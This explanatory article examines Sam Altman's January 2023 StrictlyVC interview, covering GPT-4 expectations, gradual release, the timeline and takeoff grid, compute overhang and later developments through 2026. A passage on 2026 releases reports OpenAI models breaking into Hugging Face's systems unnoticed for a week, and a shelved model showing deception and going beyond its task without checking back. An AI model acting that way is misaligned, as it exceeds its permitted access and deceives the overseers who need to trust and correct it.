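# Sam Altman's January 2023 StrictlyVC interview with Connie Loizos

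## StrictlyVC, TechCrunch and the event of 12 January 2023

On 12 January 2023 Connie Loizos interviewed Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, for about an hour in front of an audience in San Francisco. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT six weeks earlier. Loizos is a journalist who covers venture capital, the business of funding young companies in return for a share of them. She hosted the evening as part of a series named after her newsletter, StrictlyVC.

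Much of the conversation was about business, including revenue, Microsoft, Google and Altman's private investments, but people still look it up for a few other answers. Altman said that people expecting wonders from GPT-4, OpenAI's next language model, were "begging to be disappointed". He hoped that very powerful AI would come soon but then develop slowly. He also described the bad case for AI as "lights out for all of us". Bove (2023) used that phrase in the headline of a Fortune article two weeks later, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both…*.

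Altman used three terms on stage without defining them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though there is no agreed threshold for it. Capabilities are what an AI system can do, whether or not it does what people want. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. "We are very much here to build AGI," Altman told Loizos about OpenAI, and he called products and services tactics toward that goal.

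### Loizos and her newsletter

Loizos had covered startups for more than 25 years by then. By her own account in *About Connie*, she began in 1996 at the original *Red Herring*, a magazine of the dot-com years, later covered venture capital for the *San Jose Mercury News*, and moved to Thomson Reuters in 2007 before founding StrictlyVC in late 2013. StrictlyVC started as a daily email. According to They Got Acquired, a site that follows the sale of small companies, the podcast and events came later, and Loizos ran the business alone. In 2015 she also became Silicon Valley editor of TechCrunch, a technology news site with a large following among founders and investors, and she still held both jobs in January 2023.

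Altman was speaking to people who knew him and mostly wanted to know what OpenAI would sell, which affects how one reads his answers. StrictlyVC describes its events as intimate gatherings of venture capitalists, entrepreneurs and the executives who buy companies for large firms. It lists Marc Andreessen, Naval Ravikant and Altman himself among its past speakers, with Altman listed under both OpenAI and Y Combinator, the startup investor where he was previously president.

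Loizos asked early on whether there were enough guardrails for what OpenAI had already released. But someone in the audience asked the question about best and worst cases. When Altman finished answering, Loizos moved straight to a question that Alfred Lin of the investment firm Sequoia Capital had told her to ask, about how far away AGI was. Nobody followed up on Altman's best-known remark by asking how the lights would go out, which is understandable in an hour with so much to cover.

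### OpenAI that week

The StrictlyVC team called OpenAI "the hottest startup in the world at the moment". Bove (2023) reported in *OpenAI founder Sam Altman says he can imagine ways that ChatGPT 'breaks capitalism'* that ChatGPT had reached a million users in as little as five days. New York's public schools had just restricted access to it. The press was reporting talks over a sale of existing OpenAI shares at a valuation of about $29 billion. Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, was reportedly preparing to invest far more, but did not announce the investment until 23 January, eleven days after the interview.

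There was therefore a lot Altman could not discuss, and Loizos knew this but asked anyway. When she asked whether reports were right that OpenAI's technology was going into Microsoft's search engine Bing and its Office programs, he told her that she was an experienced reporter and knew he could not comment, then asked with some exasperation why she had put the question. (Microsoft unveiled the new Bing on 7 February.) He spoke more freely about the relationship itself. He said Microsoft was the only technology company he would be excited to partner with so deeply, partly because its leaders understood what was at stake with AGI and why OpenAI needed "all the weirdness" in its structure and in their agreement. The agreement did not stop OpenAI from building its own products or finding other partners.

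OpenAI's structure was unusual mostly in who gets the money. It was then a "capped-profit" company, in which investors' returns stopped at a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit that controlled the company. When Loizos remarked that OpenAI was earning something by licensing its models to startups, Altman answered, "Not much. We're very early." She asked whether competition from Google and from younger companies would turn AI into a cheap commodity. He said he hoped so to some degree, and that OpenAI would be fine even if the price fell.

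Altman was generous about Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, and less so about Google. Google had reportedly told its employees that its chatbot was too imperfect to release and might damage the company's reputation. Altman advised Loizos to hold Google to that comment when it launched something anyway.

### The earlier interview

Loizos opened the AI part of the evening by recalling that Altman had told a StrictlyVC audience "three years ago" what was coming, and that everyone had thought he was exaggerating when he was "dead serious".

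The gap was in fact closer to three and a half years. The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with risks to human survival, reposts technology videos on its blog. Lifeboat's *Sam Altman in conversation with StrictlyVC* (2023) appears to be a copy of the older recording's description. It presents Altman as newly arrived at a "capped-profit" OpenAI, a form the company took in March 2019. Loizos placed the conversation right before the Microsoft partnership, which the two companies announced in July 2019. The first interview therefore took place between those months.

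People remember the earlier interview for Altman's answer about money, which Loizos read back to him in 2023. He had said that OpenAI had "made a soft promise to investors" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. The audience had laughed, and Altman had conceded that it sounded like an episode of *Silicon Valley*, the television comedy about startups, but said it was what he actually believed.

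Reminded of this, Altman said that someone had sent him the video a few weeks earlier and that "in some sense that's what's happening". He explained that OpenAI had built something deeply imperfect and could not work out how to make money from it. It then let outside developers use the model through an API (a connection that lets other software use it), and they found uses for it by playing around. Altman granted that this was not quite the same as asking the machine.

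The story came up again in 2025 in *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, a podcast from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. By then Altman's version was closer to the original promise. He said that OpenAI had several times, once quite recently, asked a current model what the company should do and had got an insightful answer that the staff had missed. Perhaps people should take such statements both seriously and literally. He gave no example, so we can't tell how large these decisions were or whether any of them concerned investors' returns. Still, the episode partly explains why Loizos and her guests listened as they did in 2023, since they had already laughed at him once.

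### Recordings and transcripts

Two sources support the date of 12 January 2023. An event listing, *StrictlyVC INSIDER "Ringing in 2023" Evening*, puts the gathering at 415 Mission Street in San Francisco from 5 to 9 p.m. that day, but does not name Altman. Lifeboat's *StrictlyVC in conversation with Sam Altman, part two (OpenAI)* (2023), a copy of StrictlyVC's description of its own video posted on Wednesday 18 January, places the interview "late last week", which is consistent with Thursday 12 January.

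StrictlyVC split the recording into two clips. The first covers Altman's investments, especially Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company that he called "the other thing beside OpenAI that I spend a lot of time on". Lifeboat's *StrictlyVC in conversation with Sam Altman, part one* also lists Twitter, supersonic jets, making babies out of skin cells, and why crypto did not much interest him. The second clip is the one people quote. StrictlyVC billed it as exclusively about artificial intelligence, but the audience also asked one question about fusion plants and one about the condition of San Francisco.

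Loizos wrote about the evening for TechCrunch in two articles, dated 16 and 17 January. She also used the interview in an episode of her podcast, StrictlyVC Download, titled *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on ChatGPT and Our Future with AI*. Before the interview, her co-host Alex Gove, a former journalist and venture capitalist, muses about where AI is heading.

The video is the best source for exact wording. The next best is hello-ai-forum's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023), a Japanese-language page with an unedited transcript of the second clip, false starts included, made with OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper. Most of its errors are harmless, such as "ChachiPT" for ChatGPT, "DALI" for the image generator DALL-E, and "anthropic arrival" for "Anthropic, a rival".

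The lack of speaker labels is a worse problem. At one point Loizos asks about an engineer whom Google suspended after he came to think its chatbot was sentient, and Altman replies that he basically remembers only the headline. The text then runs straight into the remark that the man "sounded like a crackpot". Loizos is the speaker, since she goes on in the same sentence to tease Altman about why "you rushed out" ChatGPT, but a hurried reader would attribute the remark to Altman.

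Many readers in AI safety know the version titled *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, which a member of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, posted the week after the event. It has speaker labels and is far easier to read. The member lightly edited an automated transcript for clarity and cut the parts unrelated to safety, marking each gap. The cuts include the discussions of Bing, the suspended engineer and homework.

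The editing seems to have done little harm to the famous passages. The two texts of the "lights out" answer differ almost only in how often Altman says "like" and "you know". Elsewhere, each can be used to correct the other. The machine transcript has Altman saying that people will disagree about "when and there" to declare victory on AGI, which makes sense only as the forum version's "when and where". The forum version has him mention "ChatGPT3", a product that never existed, where the machine transcript has "ChatGPT". A quotation that appears in both texts is probably safe, but where they differ, one has to check the video. Neither text covers the first clip.

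### The sale to Yahoo and afterwards

The interview was a StrictlyVC event, not a TechCrunch one, although Loizos worked for TechCrunch and published her articles there. TechCrunch's owner, Yahoo, bought StrictlyVC more than seven months later.

Yahoo announced the purchase of StrictlyVC on 29 August 2023 in *Connie Loizos Appointed General Manager and Editor-in-Chief of TechCrunch* (2023). Loizos took over from Matthew Panzarino as head of TechCrunch, and StrictlyVC became a sub-brand of the site. Loizos dates the acquisition to September, perhaps because the deal closed then. Yahoo named Altman and Andreessen as examples of the guests who had made StrictlyVC's events well known.

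Axios' *TechCrunch acquires StrictlyVC, appoints Connie Loizos to lead* gives the fullest account of the business. StrictlyVC had 60,000 free email subscribers and made a profit from sponsors of its newsletter, podcast and events. Loizos told Axios that she had not been looking to sell until Yahoo's chief executive, Jim Lanzone, proposed it, and that TechCrunch was the only home she could see for the business. Neither side disclosed a price. In a post quoted by Talking Biz News, she promised readers that the newsletter would stay daily and that there would be more original reporting and "more intimate events".

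On 21 March 2025, Yahoo agreed to sell TechCrunch to Regent, an investment firm that had bought the publisher of *PCWorld* and *Macworld* earlier that week. The terms were again secret, but Axios' *Yahoo sells TechCrunch to investment firm Regent* (2025) notes that the deal needed no regulatory review. Deals above roughly $100 million normally do, so the price was presumably lower. Loizos stayed on as editor-in-chief and general manager. Carmona (2025), in *TechCrunch acquired by Regent, ending Yahoo ownership*, reported that the company expected no major changes apart from a move to new offices.

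Regent seems to have acquired StrictlyVC along with TechCrunch, but the evidence is indirect. Loizos was still running both in 2026. A June 2026 episode of the StrictlyVC podcast, listed on Audible, comes from a StrictlyVC event in Athens and introduces her as TechCrunch's editor-in-chief. In August she was still writing for the newsletter, which invited subscribers to an evening in New York on 10 September with the investors Deven Parekh and Keith Rabois.

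## GPT-4, gradual release and other predictions that can be checked

Loizos asked whether GPT-4 would come out in the first quarter of 2023 or the first half. Altman gave no date, saying it would come out "at some point", once OpenAI was confident it could do so safely and responsibly. He also predicted more generally that OpenAI would release technology "much more slowly than people would like" and hold it back for much longer than they wanted. He said he understood that people wanted "the shiny toy", but thought they would eventually be happy with the approach.

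OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, two months after the interview and within the earlier of the two periods Loizos had suggested.

### The chart and the disappointment

Loizos also mentioned a picture comparing GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, with what people expected of GPT-4. She found it "a little bit scary". Altman had seen it on Twitter too. When she asked if it was accurate, his whole answer in the machine transcript is "No". Futurism quotes him as calling it "complete bullshit", a phrase the speech-recognition model seems to have missed.

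She didn't describe the picture further, but it was almost certainly one of the charts then going around that compared the models by their number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and the charts showed GPT-4 with 100 trillion, about 570 times as many.

A writer who helped spread the figure later apologized and explained its origin in The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*. In August 2021 *Wired* quoted Andrew Feldman, head of the chip company Cerebras, who had gathered from talking to OpenAI that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters and would not be ready for several years. The writer put the number in a headline the next month. Altman denied it at an online meetup soon afterwards, but he asked the audience not to repeat what he said there, which probably limited how far the correction spread. Two versions of the chart eventually got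 five million views on Twitter combined. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size when it released the model, but Altman had ruled out 100 trillion parameters more than a year before Loizos asked.

His next remark became a headline. "People are begging to be disappointed," he said. "And they will be." He immediately explained that people expected roughly an AGI from OpenAI, but "we don't have an actual AGI", so "we're gonna disappoint those people". His claim was narrower than a prediction that GPT-4 would be a disappointment, because it concerned people who thought the next model would match a human at most intellectual work.

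Loizos (2023) kept the condition in *That Microsoft deal isn't exclusive, video is coming, and more*, writing that GPT-4 would disappoint people "with that expectation". The Verge quoted only the first half of Altman's remark in the headline of *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*. On the day GPT-4 was released, Fortune (2023) recalled that Altman had "set the bar low by suggesting people will be disappointed". The next day, a second Fortune (2023) article quoted the fuller remark.

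The difference matters when judging the prediction. The prediction as Altman worded it was nearly certain to come true, since hardly anyone thinks GPT-4 was an AGI. The headline version looks poor, because GPT-4 got top-level scores on several standardized tests, including the bar exam. But GPT-4 still invented facts, and Altman tweeted on release day that it seemed more impressive at first than after longer use. He had said much the same in the interview about ChatGPT and similar systems, which he called "impressive but not robust".

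### The case for gradual release

Altman assumed that the whole industry would have much stronger systems within a few years, whatever OpenAI did, so society could encounter them either gradually or all at once. He argued that people, institutions and policymakers learn what a technology can and can't do by using it, and that it is better for them to start early than to have someone "drop a super powerful AGI in the world". ChatGPT was already disrupting homework, and he preferred to begin changes like that "where the stakes are still relatively low". OpenAI would therefore release "a very weak and imperfect system" and improve it in small steps over that year and the next.

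Altman acknowledged that COVID had shown him society can adapt to massive changes faster than he would have thought, which makes gradual release less urgent. He still preferred it because he expected the economic impact to be so large.

OpenAI had been releasing its models gradually since 2020, when it opened GPT-3 to developers. Developers also had access to the model behind ChatGPT for about ten months before the chatbot's release. Altman admitted that ChatGPT's reception had surprised even him, though it should have surprised hardly anyone if gradual release prepares people. He would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything", meaning a tenth of the hype and users, and he wanted to work out why he had been "miscalibrated".

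The most likely explanation is that releasing a model to developers does not expose the wider public to it. ChatGPT improved capabilities only slightly but widened access greatly, because anyone could now talk to the model for free. Altman said that OpenAI had kept urging developers to build something like it and that they "wouldn't quite do it". A reader of the forum transcript replied that OpenAI's own rules had long forbidden most of the interesting chatbots. If so, the company's caution made the eventual release more abrupt.

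### Competition and the pace

Another reader of that transcript doubted that OpenAI could keep choosing its own pace. The reader thought that OpenAI could perhaps wait for now until society was ready, but that the market would soon create strong incentives to race, and might already have done so. The reader couldn't see how Altman reconciled waiting with his hope for competition.

Altman told Loizos that competition was good, at least until AGI, and that he wanted several AGIs in the world so that there would be room for different viewpoints and nobody would get too powerful. This is compatible with gradual release if rivals compete on price and quality but not on who ships first. He also said the profit cap left OpenAI without an incentive to capture "all of the infinite dollars out there", which partly answers the concern that competition would rush releases. But he did not say what OpenAI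 would do if a less careful rival were about to release something first.

The reader's worry looked reasonable within weeks. Google, which had been holding its chatbot back, announced Bard on 6 February 2023. Some people on the forum thought ChatGPT had sped up the race, and one pointed out that Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant long before and kept it for research. On this view, releasing early gives society more practice with AI but also shortens the time it has to adapt.

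OpenAI later accepted much of the objection. When it revised its safety rules in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still wrote that competition "drives progress, gives people choice" and helps prevent a concentration of power. But they also proposed limits that would bind every developer. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes their reasoning, which is that a lab that holds back on its own can lose ground to its competitors.

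### How long OpenAI has waited

"More slowly than people would like" is hard to test, because people want different things, but the dates allow a rough check.

GPT-4's release fits what Altman said fairly well. In *Our approach to AI safety*, published in April 2023, OpenAI wrote that it had spent more than six months after the end of training making the model safer before releasing it. Its system card, the safety document it published with GPT-4, dates the preparations from early August 2022. So when Altman was playing down the rumors on stage, OpenAI had been testing the finished model for about five months. However, Microsoft revealed on release day that its new Bing had been running on GPT-4 since February, so some of the public was using the model five weeks before the official launch.

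In July 2025 Altman indefinitely delayed the release of a model that anyone would be able to download and run, though the delay lasted less than a month. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes his reason for the delay, that once the weights (the model's learned parameters) are out, "they can't be pulled back". Gradual release assumes that a developer can correct mistakes as it goes, so it was sensible to make an exception here.

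By then OpenAI had written thresholds for such decisions in its *Preparedness Framework*. The framework requires OpenAI to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with "High" capabilities before releasing it, and to have safeguards for a model with "Critical" capabilities even during development.

These rules came under strain in the summer of 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns, approving access customer by customer. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI models then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI did not know for a week. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had critical hacking capabilities, and it slowed the release (Axios, *OpenAI slows release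 of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), so in this case OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its closest rival.

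It did not slow for long. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported the launch on 3 September, less than four weeks after the warning. Selected organizations got the model first, and paying customers were due to get it within days. OpenAI had by then placed the model at the critical level, meaning that it might be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, followed later that month.

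On 28 September OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its task without checking back. That willingness was closely related to the model's selling point. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that people had expected a major improvement in handling tasks without human help. An Associated Press story in Japan Today, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called the decision a delay, but Ray reported that OpenAI would not release the model at all.

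This is the clearest case of OpenAI keeping Altman's promise, since it gave up a release that was only weeks away. But OpenAI's releases have come faster than Altman suggested in 2023, when he described a system that would get a little better perhaps twice a year. In September 2026 OpenAI released three models and had a fourth planned for the next month, a pace Gangwar called "breakneck speed".

The pressure on Altman had also changed by 2026. In 2023 he was defending the wait for GPT-4 to people who were impatient for it. In September 2026, after resignations and public warnings from former researchers, he discussed a voluntary pause with rival labs at a staff meeting (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). Days later he publicly backed "pacing" AI development and said it would be worth the cost (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices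 Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026).

The 2023 argument also relied on unreleased models being safe. That was reasonable for GPT-4, but one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. OpenAI now says the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capabilities. Withholding such a model for longer protects the public only if the company can contain it in the meantime.

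### Video, search, the profit cap and fusion

Except on video, Altman's other forecasts that evening were less guarded. Asked whether an OpenAI video model was coming, he said it was, but that it "could be pretty soon" or "could take a while". OpenAI showed its video model, Sora, in February 2024 and released it that December, nearly two years after the interview. He was right that a model would come, but his timing was too vague to check.

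He did better on search. Some people were calling ChatGPT the end of Google, and Altman replied that such predictions are usually wrong because the big company "gets to make a counter move". He guessed that people would keep using Google the same way "for quite some time". Google made its largest countermove in May 2024, when it began putting AI-written summaries above its links for users across the US. Until then, search had looked much as it did in January 2023.

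Altman's clearest wrong prediction was about OpenAI's profit cap. He said that AGI was so different from other businesses that "the cap will turn out to be super important", and he imagined OpenAI giving away profits above the cap as cash or spending them on science through a nonprofit. In May 2025 he told employees that OpenAI would replace the cap with ordinary shares, and the company completed the change that October. He said the cap had made sense when one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many good AGI companies, which is the world he had told Loizos he wanted.

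The fusion forecast is still open. An audience member asked when a commercial plant would produce electricity economically. Altman answered that "by like 2028", given good luck with regulators, "we could be plugging them into the grid", but he did not say "economically". Helion, the fusion company he backed, agreed in May 2023 to supply Microsoft with power from 2028 and started work on the plant's site in Washington state in July 2025.

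## When AGI would come, how fast, and whether progress makes it safer

Loizos passed on Alfred Lin's question about how far away AGI was. Lin expected that Altman would "probably tell you sooner than you thought".

Altman did not name a year or even a decade for AGI. "The closer we get, the harder time I have answering," he said, because he expected AGI to arrive more gradually than people think, with no clear line to cross. He added that people would disagree hugely about when to "declare victory on the AGI thing".

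According to TechCrunch's article about the event, Altman said that AGI is closer than one might imagine. *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* has no such statement from him, although it skips parts of the conversation. The closest wording in it is Lin's guess. The paraphrase is reasonable, since Altman did say he expected a short wait, but it makes his answer sound more like a forecast than it was.

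### The two-by-two grid

Altman asked Loizos to imagine a grid built from two questions: how long it will be until AGI arrives (the timeline), and how quickly the first AGI will lead to far more powerful systems (the takeoff). A slow takeoff lasts years, while a fast one lasts days to months.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Short timeline | Little time to prepare, then years to study real AGI systems as they improve | Little time to prepare and little time to react |
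| Long timeline | Plenty of time before AGI and years to adapt after it | Plenty of time before AGI, but nothing to study until it arrives, and then a sudden jump |

Altman thought we were heading toward a short timeline to AGI with a slow takeoff. He also thought this was the safest outcome, and it was the one he most hoped for.

A long timeline with a slow takeoff ought to be safer than the short timeline Altman chose, because it gives people time at both stages. One reader of the forum transcript called his choice the biggest surprise in the interview. The reader would have understood if Altman had said "better", because many people want AGI's benefits soon for themselves and their families, but he said "safest". The reader could only guess why, suggesting that after a long delay the Chinese government might take the lead and care less about safety.

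Altman didn't tell Loizos why he thought short timelines with a slow takeoff would be safest. He gave his reasons six weeks later in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post on OpenAI's website. He wrote that shorter timelines seem "more amenable to coordination" and more likely to bring a slow takeoff, which gives people more time to learn by experiment how to make AI safe. He also wrote that "many of us" at OpenAI consider this combination the safest, but he didn't call it the most likely, as he had in the interview.

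So the two questions in the grid are linked. Altman made the link explicit in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. According to the transcript in *What can we learn from Lex Fridman's interview with Sam Altman?*, he said he was "very afraid of the fast take-offs" and that a slow takeoff is hard to have on a long timeline. He was treating a long timeline with a slow takeoff as mostly unavailable, which answers the forum reader's puzzle if he was right about the link.

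The case for coordination is that in early 2023 only a handful of companies could build the most advanced models. Nearly all were Western, and several had leaders who took the risks seriously. Building the models also took so much computing power that outsiders could tell who was trying. With more time, more companies and countries would catch up, and more of them would have to agree to slow down at a dangerous moment. This seems right, but an early start helps only if the companies use it to coordinate, and critics on LessWrong thought ChatGPT had made them less likely to do so.

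### Compute overhang

Altman's other reason was "less of a compute overhang". A compute overhang is existing computing power that a new AI method could use immediately, causing a sudden jump in AI capability.

Suppose that a single discovery makes AGI possible and that each copy of the AGI needs a fixed amount of computing power. In the first case, the discovery comes when all the world's chips could run a thousand copies. A thousand tireless researchers would matter, but the world has millions of human ones. To run a million copies, companies would need a thousand times as many chips. If the stock of chips doubles every year, this takes about ten years, because ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. Companies would also have to build factories and power plants, which governments could see, so governments would have chances to step in.

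In the second case, the discovery comes ten years later, and chips keep doubling in the meantime. By the day of the discovery, there are enough for a million copies. The chips are being used for other work, but their owners can switch them over. A build-up that took ten years in the first case might take weeks.

Both worlds have a million copies in year ten, so discovering AGI early does not in itself make a million AGIs less dangerous. It means people spend those ten years living with a smaller but growing number of AGIs instead of none. Altman's argument works only if they learn more about safety that way than they would in ten years without AGI.

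In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reconstructs a version of the argument that also covers better methods. In this version, researchers who work hard now will find most of the easy improvements, and further progress will then depend on computing power, which grows slowly and visibly. If they don't find these improvements, an AI somewhat smarter than people could find them itself and become much smarter before anyone noticed.

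The example is too simple because it keeps the cost of each copy fixed. If the first thousand copies work on AI research and halve that cost every year, the number of copies quadruples yearly and passes a million after five years. Society would then have given up ten years before AGI in exchange for only five years of takeoff.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much more valuable the later years are. A writer quoted in the LessWrong discussion of Altman's post argued that if losing one year now gains half a year later, the later years must be twice as valuable to break even. The writer thought they might be worth much more, because most safety research becomes far more useful close to the danger. But the writer also thought faster progress had probably turned from helpful to harmful around the release of GPT-3 in 2020, before Altman used this argument to justify speed.

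Another LessWrong reader questioned the premise, arguing that companies in 2023 could still spend far more on computing power than they were spending. If AGI arrived very soon, companies could therefore increase its computing power quickly and by a lot, which is itself a kind of overhang.

### Less time and more chips

The simplest objection is that a short timeline leaves less time to solve the safety problem. Alexander calls this "burning timeline." He notes that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, around 2043, but after the recent progress they expected it in 2031. Alexander suspected they had overreacted, but if they were right, alignment researchers had eight years left instead of twenty. A chatbot that harms nobody can still do damage if it speeds up the whole field.

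Alexander took the arguments for speed seriously but came to doubt them. One is that a careful company should build a lead now and use it to slow down later. But he pointed out that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months, so the lead disappeared and the lost time was not regained. The alignment researchers he spoke to also said they already had enough work with existing models. The plan also depends on companies giving up profitable releases later, when the stakes are highest, and on governments responding sensibly to the first serious accident.

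This last doubt seems the most important, because the drawbacks of moving fast are immediate, while the benefits depend on restraint that nobody can guarantee.

Critics based a second objection on Altman's own plans. In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* that this contradicted the post from a year earlier. In the example above, more chips would mean more copies on the first day. Lovely doubted that Altman would get the money, but calculated that even 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's global spending on chipmaking equipment. He wrote that if Altman had changed his mind about overhangs, it would be great to hear it from him.

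Altman kept building. On a visit to a data-center site in Texas in September 2025, he called the site "just a small fraction of what we're building" and said that all of the construction still wouldn't meet the demand for ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025). Chips in constant use still count towards the overhang, even if they aren't a stockpile waiting for a discovery, because a company can move them from a chatbot to an AGI much faster than it can build new ones. A somewhat better defense than high demand is that researchers need chips for their experiments, so more chips might bring the discovery forward as well as enlarge the jump. It's hard to say which effect is greater.

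Readers of Lovely's article offered other defenses. One argued that a bigger lead would give OpenAI more control at the crucial moment, though another objected that the reported plan was to build factories around the world, not to reserve chips for OpenAI. A third suggested that Altman thinks faster AI is good for people alive today. That may well be true, and it would explain the chip plan, but it isn't an argument that speed makes AI safer.

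### The takeoff so far

Altman became more willing to give dates. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days". Morris (2024) calculated in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'* that 2,000 days is five and a half years and 5,000 is almost fourteen. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". Later that year he said that "the takeoff has started", a line quoted in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*. In September 2026, less than four years after the interview, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and welcomed people to "the AGI era".

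The short timeline has therefore held up well, as far as a prediction without a date can be tested. His expectation that AGI's arrival would be blurry has also held up well. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that daily life mostly carried on as before after AI passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person.

The slow takeoff is more doubtful, and Altman himself has revised that part. In an interview in India on 20 February 2026, he said, "It's going to be a faster takeoff than I originally thought," and called this "stressful and anxiety-inducing". The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* reports that he also described AGI as "pretty close" and said OpenAI's internal models were speeding up its own research. According to VibeCodeHQ's *Sam Altman*, the interviewer, Anant Goenka, had asked about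 the resignation of a safety leader at Anthropic. Outlook Business reported that, the day before the interview, Altman had told a summit that more of the world's intellectual capacity might be inside data centers than outside them by 2028.

Someone who expected ten years and now expects three could also say "faster than I originally thought", so the phrase need not mean fast in the sense of the grid. Still, Altman was moving from the cell he had called safest towards the one that leaves the least time.

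Two sets of measurements from November 2026 give a better idea of the speed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much of the company's research its AI agents can do. In October they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. The results varied a lot by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). OpenAI still described humans as central to AI development.

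The other measurements concern Anthropic, where METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. AP (2026) reported simply that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. However, much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and messier work may not have sped up as much.

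The estimate is also quite uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). A year's progress would take about eleven months at the low end and about four at the high end. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Outsiders can't resolve the uncertainty because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

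The cause of the speed-up matters more to Altman's argument than its exact size. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. This resembles the version of the example in which AGI copies make later copies cheaper, where starting early offers little protection. *Planning for AGI and beyond* warned that an AGI able to speed up its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly. But if AI research can accelerate itself without a stockpile of chips, the grid makes a short timeline look safer than it is.

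A doubled pace is still far from a takeoff in days. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

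Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to the trend in September by calling on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asking for mandatory safety rules. Altman had expected a short timeline to make coordination easier, but his chief scientist was still asking for it.

### Capabilities and alignment

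How much a fast takeoff matters depends partly on whether safety improves along with capabilities. Altman thought it largely would. Just before the question about AGI, he said that capabilities and alignment are "almost the same thing", and that deep learning, the method behind ChatGPT and similar models, was "just gonna solve all of these problems". He complained that people treat the two as "orthogonal vectors", meaning that progress in one does nothing for the other, and so see capabilities researchers as bad and alignment researchers as good. He granted that this view sounds reasonable.

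His best evidence was ChatGPT. The original GPT-3 was trained to continue text, and it often failed to do what the user wanted. OpenAI then asked people to compare the model's answers and trained it to produce the kind they preferred, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The new models were more useful because they followed instructions better, and safer because they refused more harmful requests. It is hard to separate that training into capabilities work and alignment work. Greater ability can also improve safety directly, since a model has to understand what people want before it can do it.

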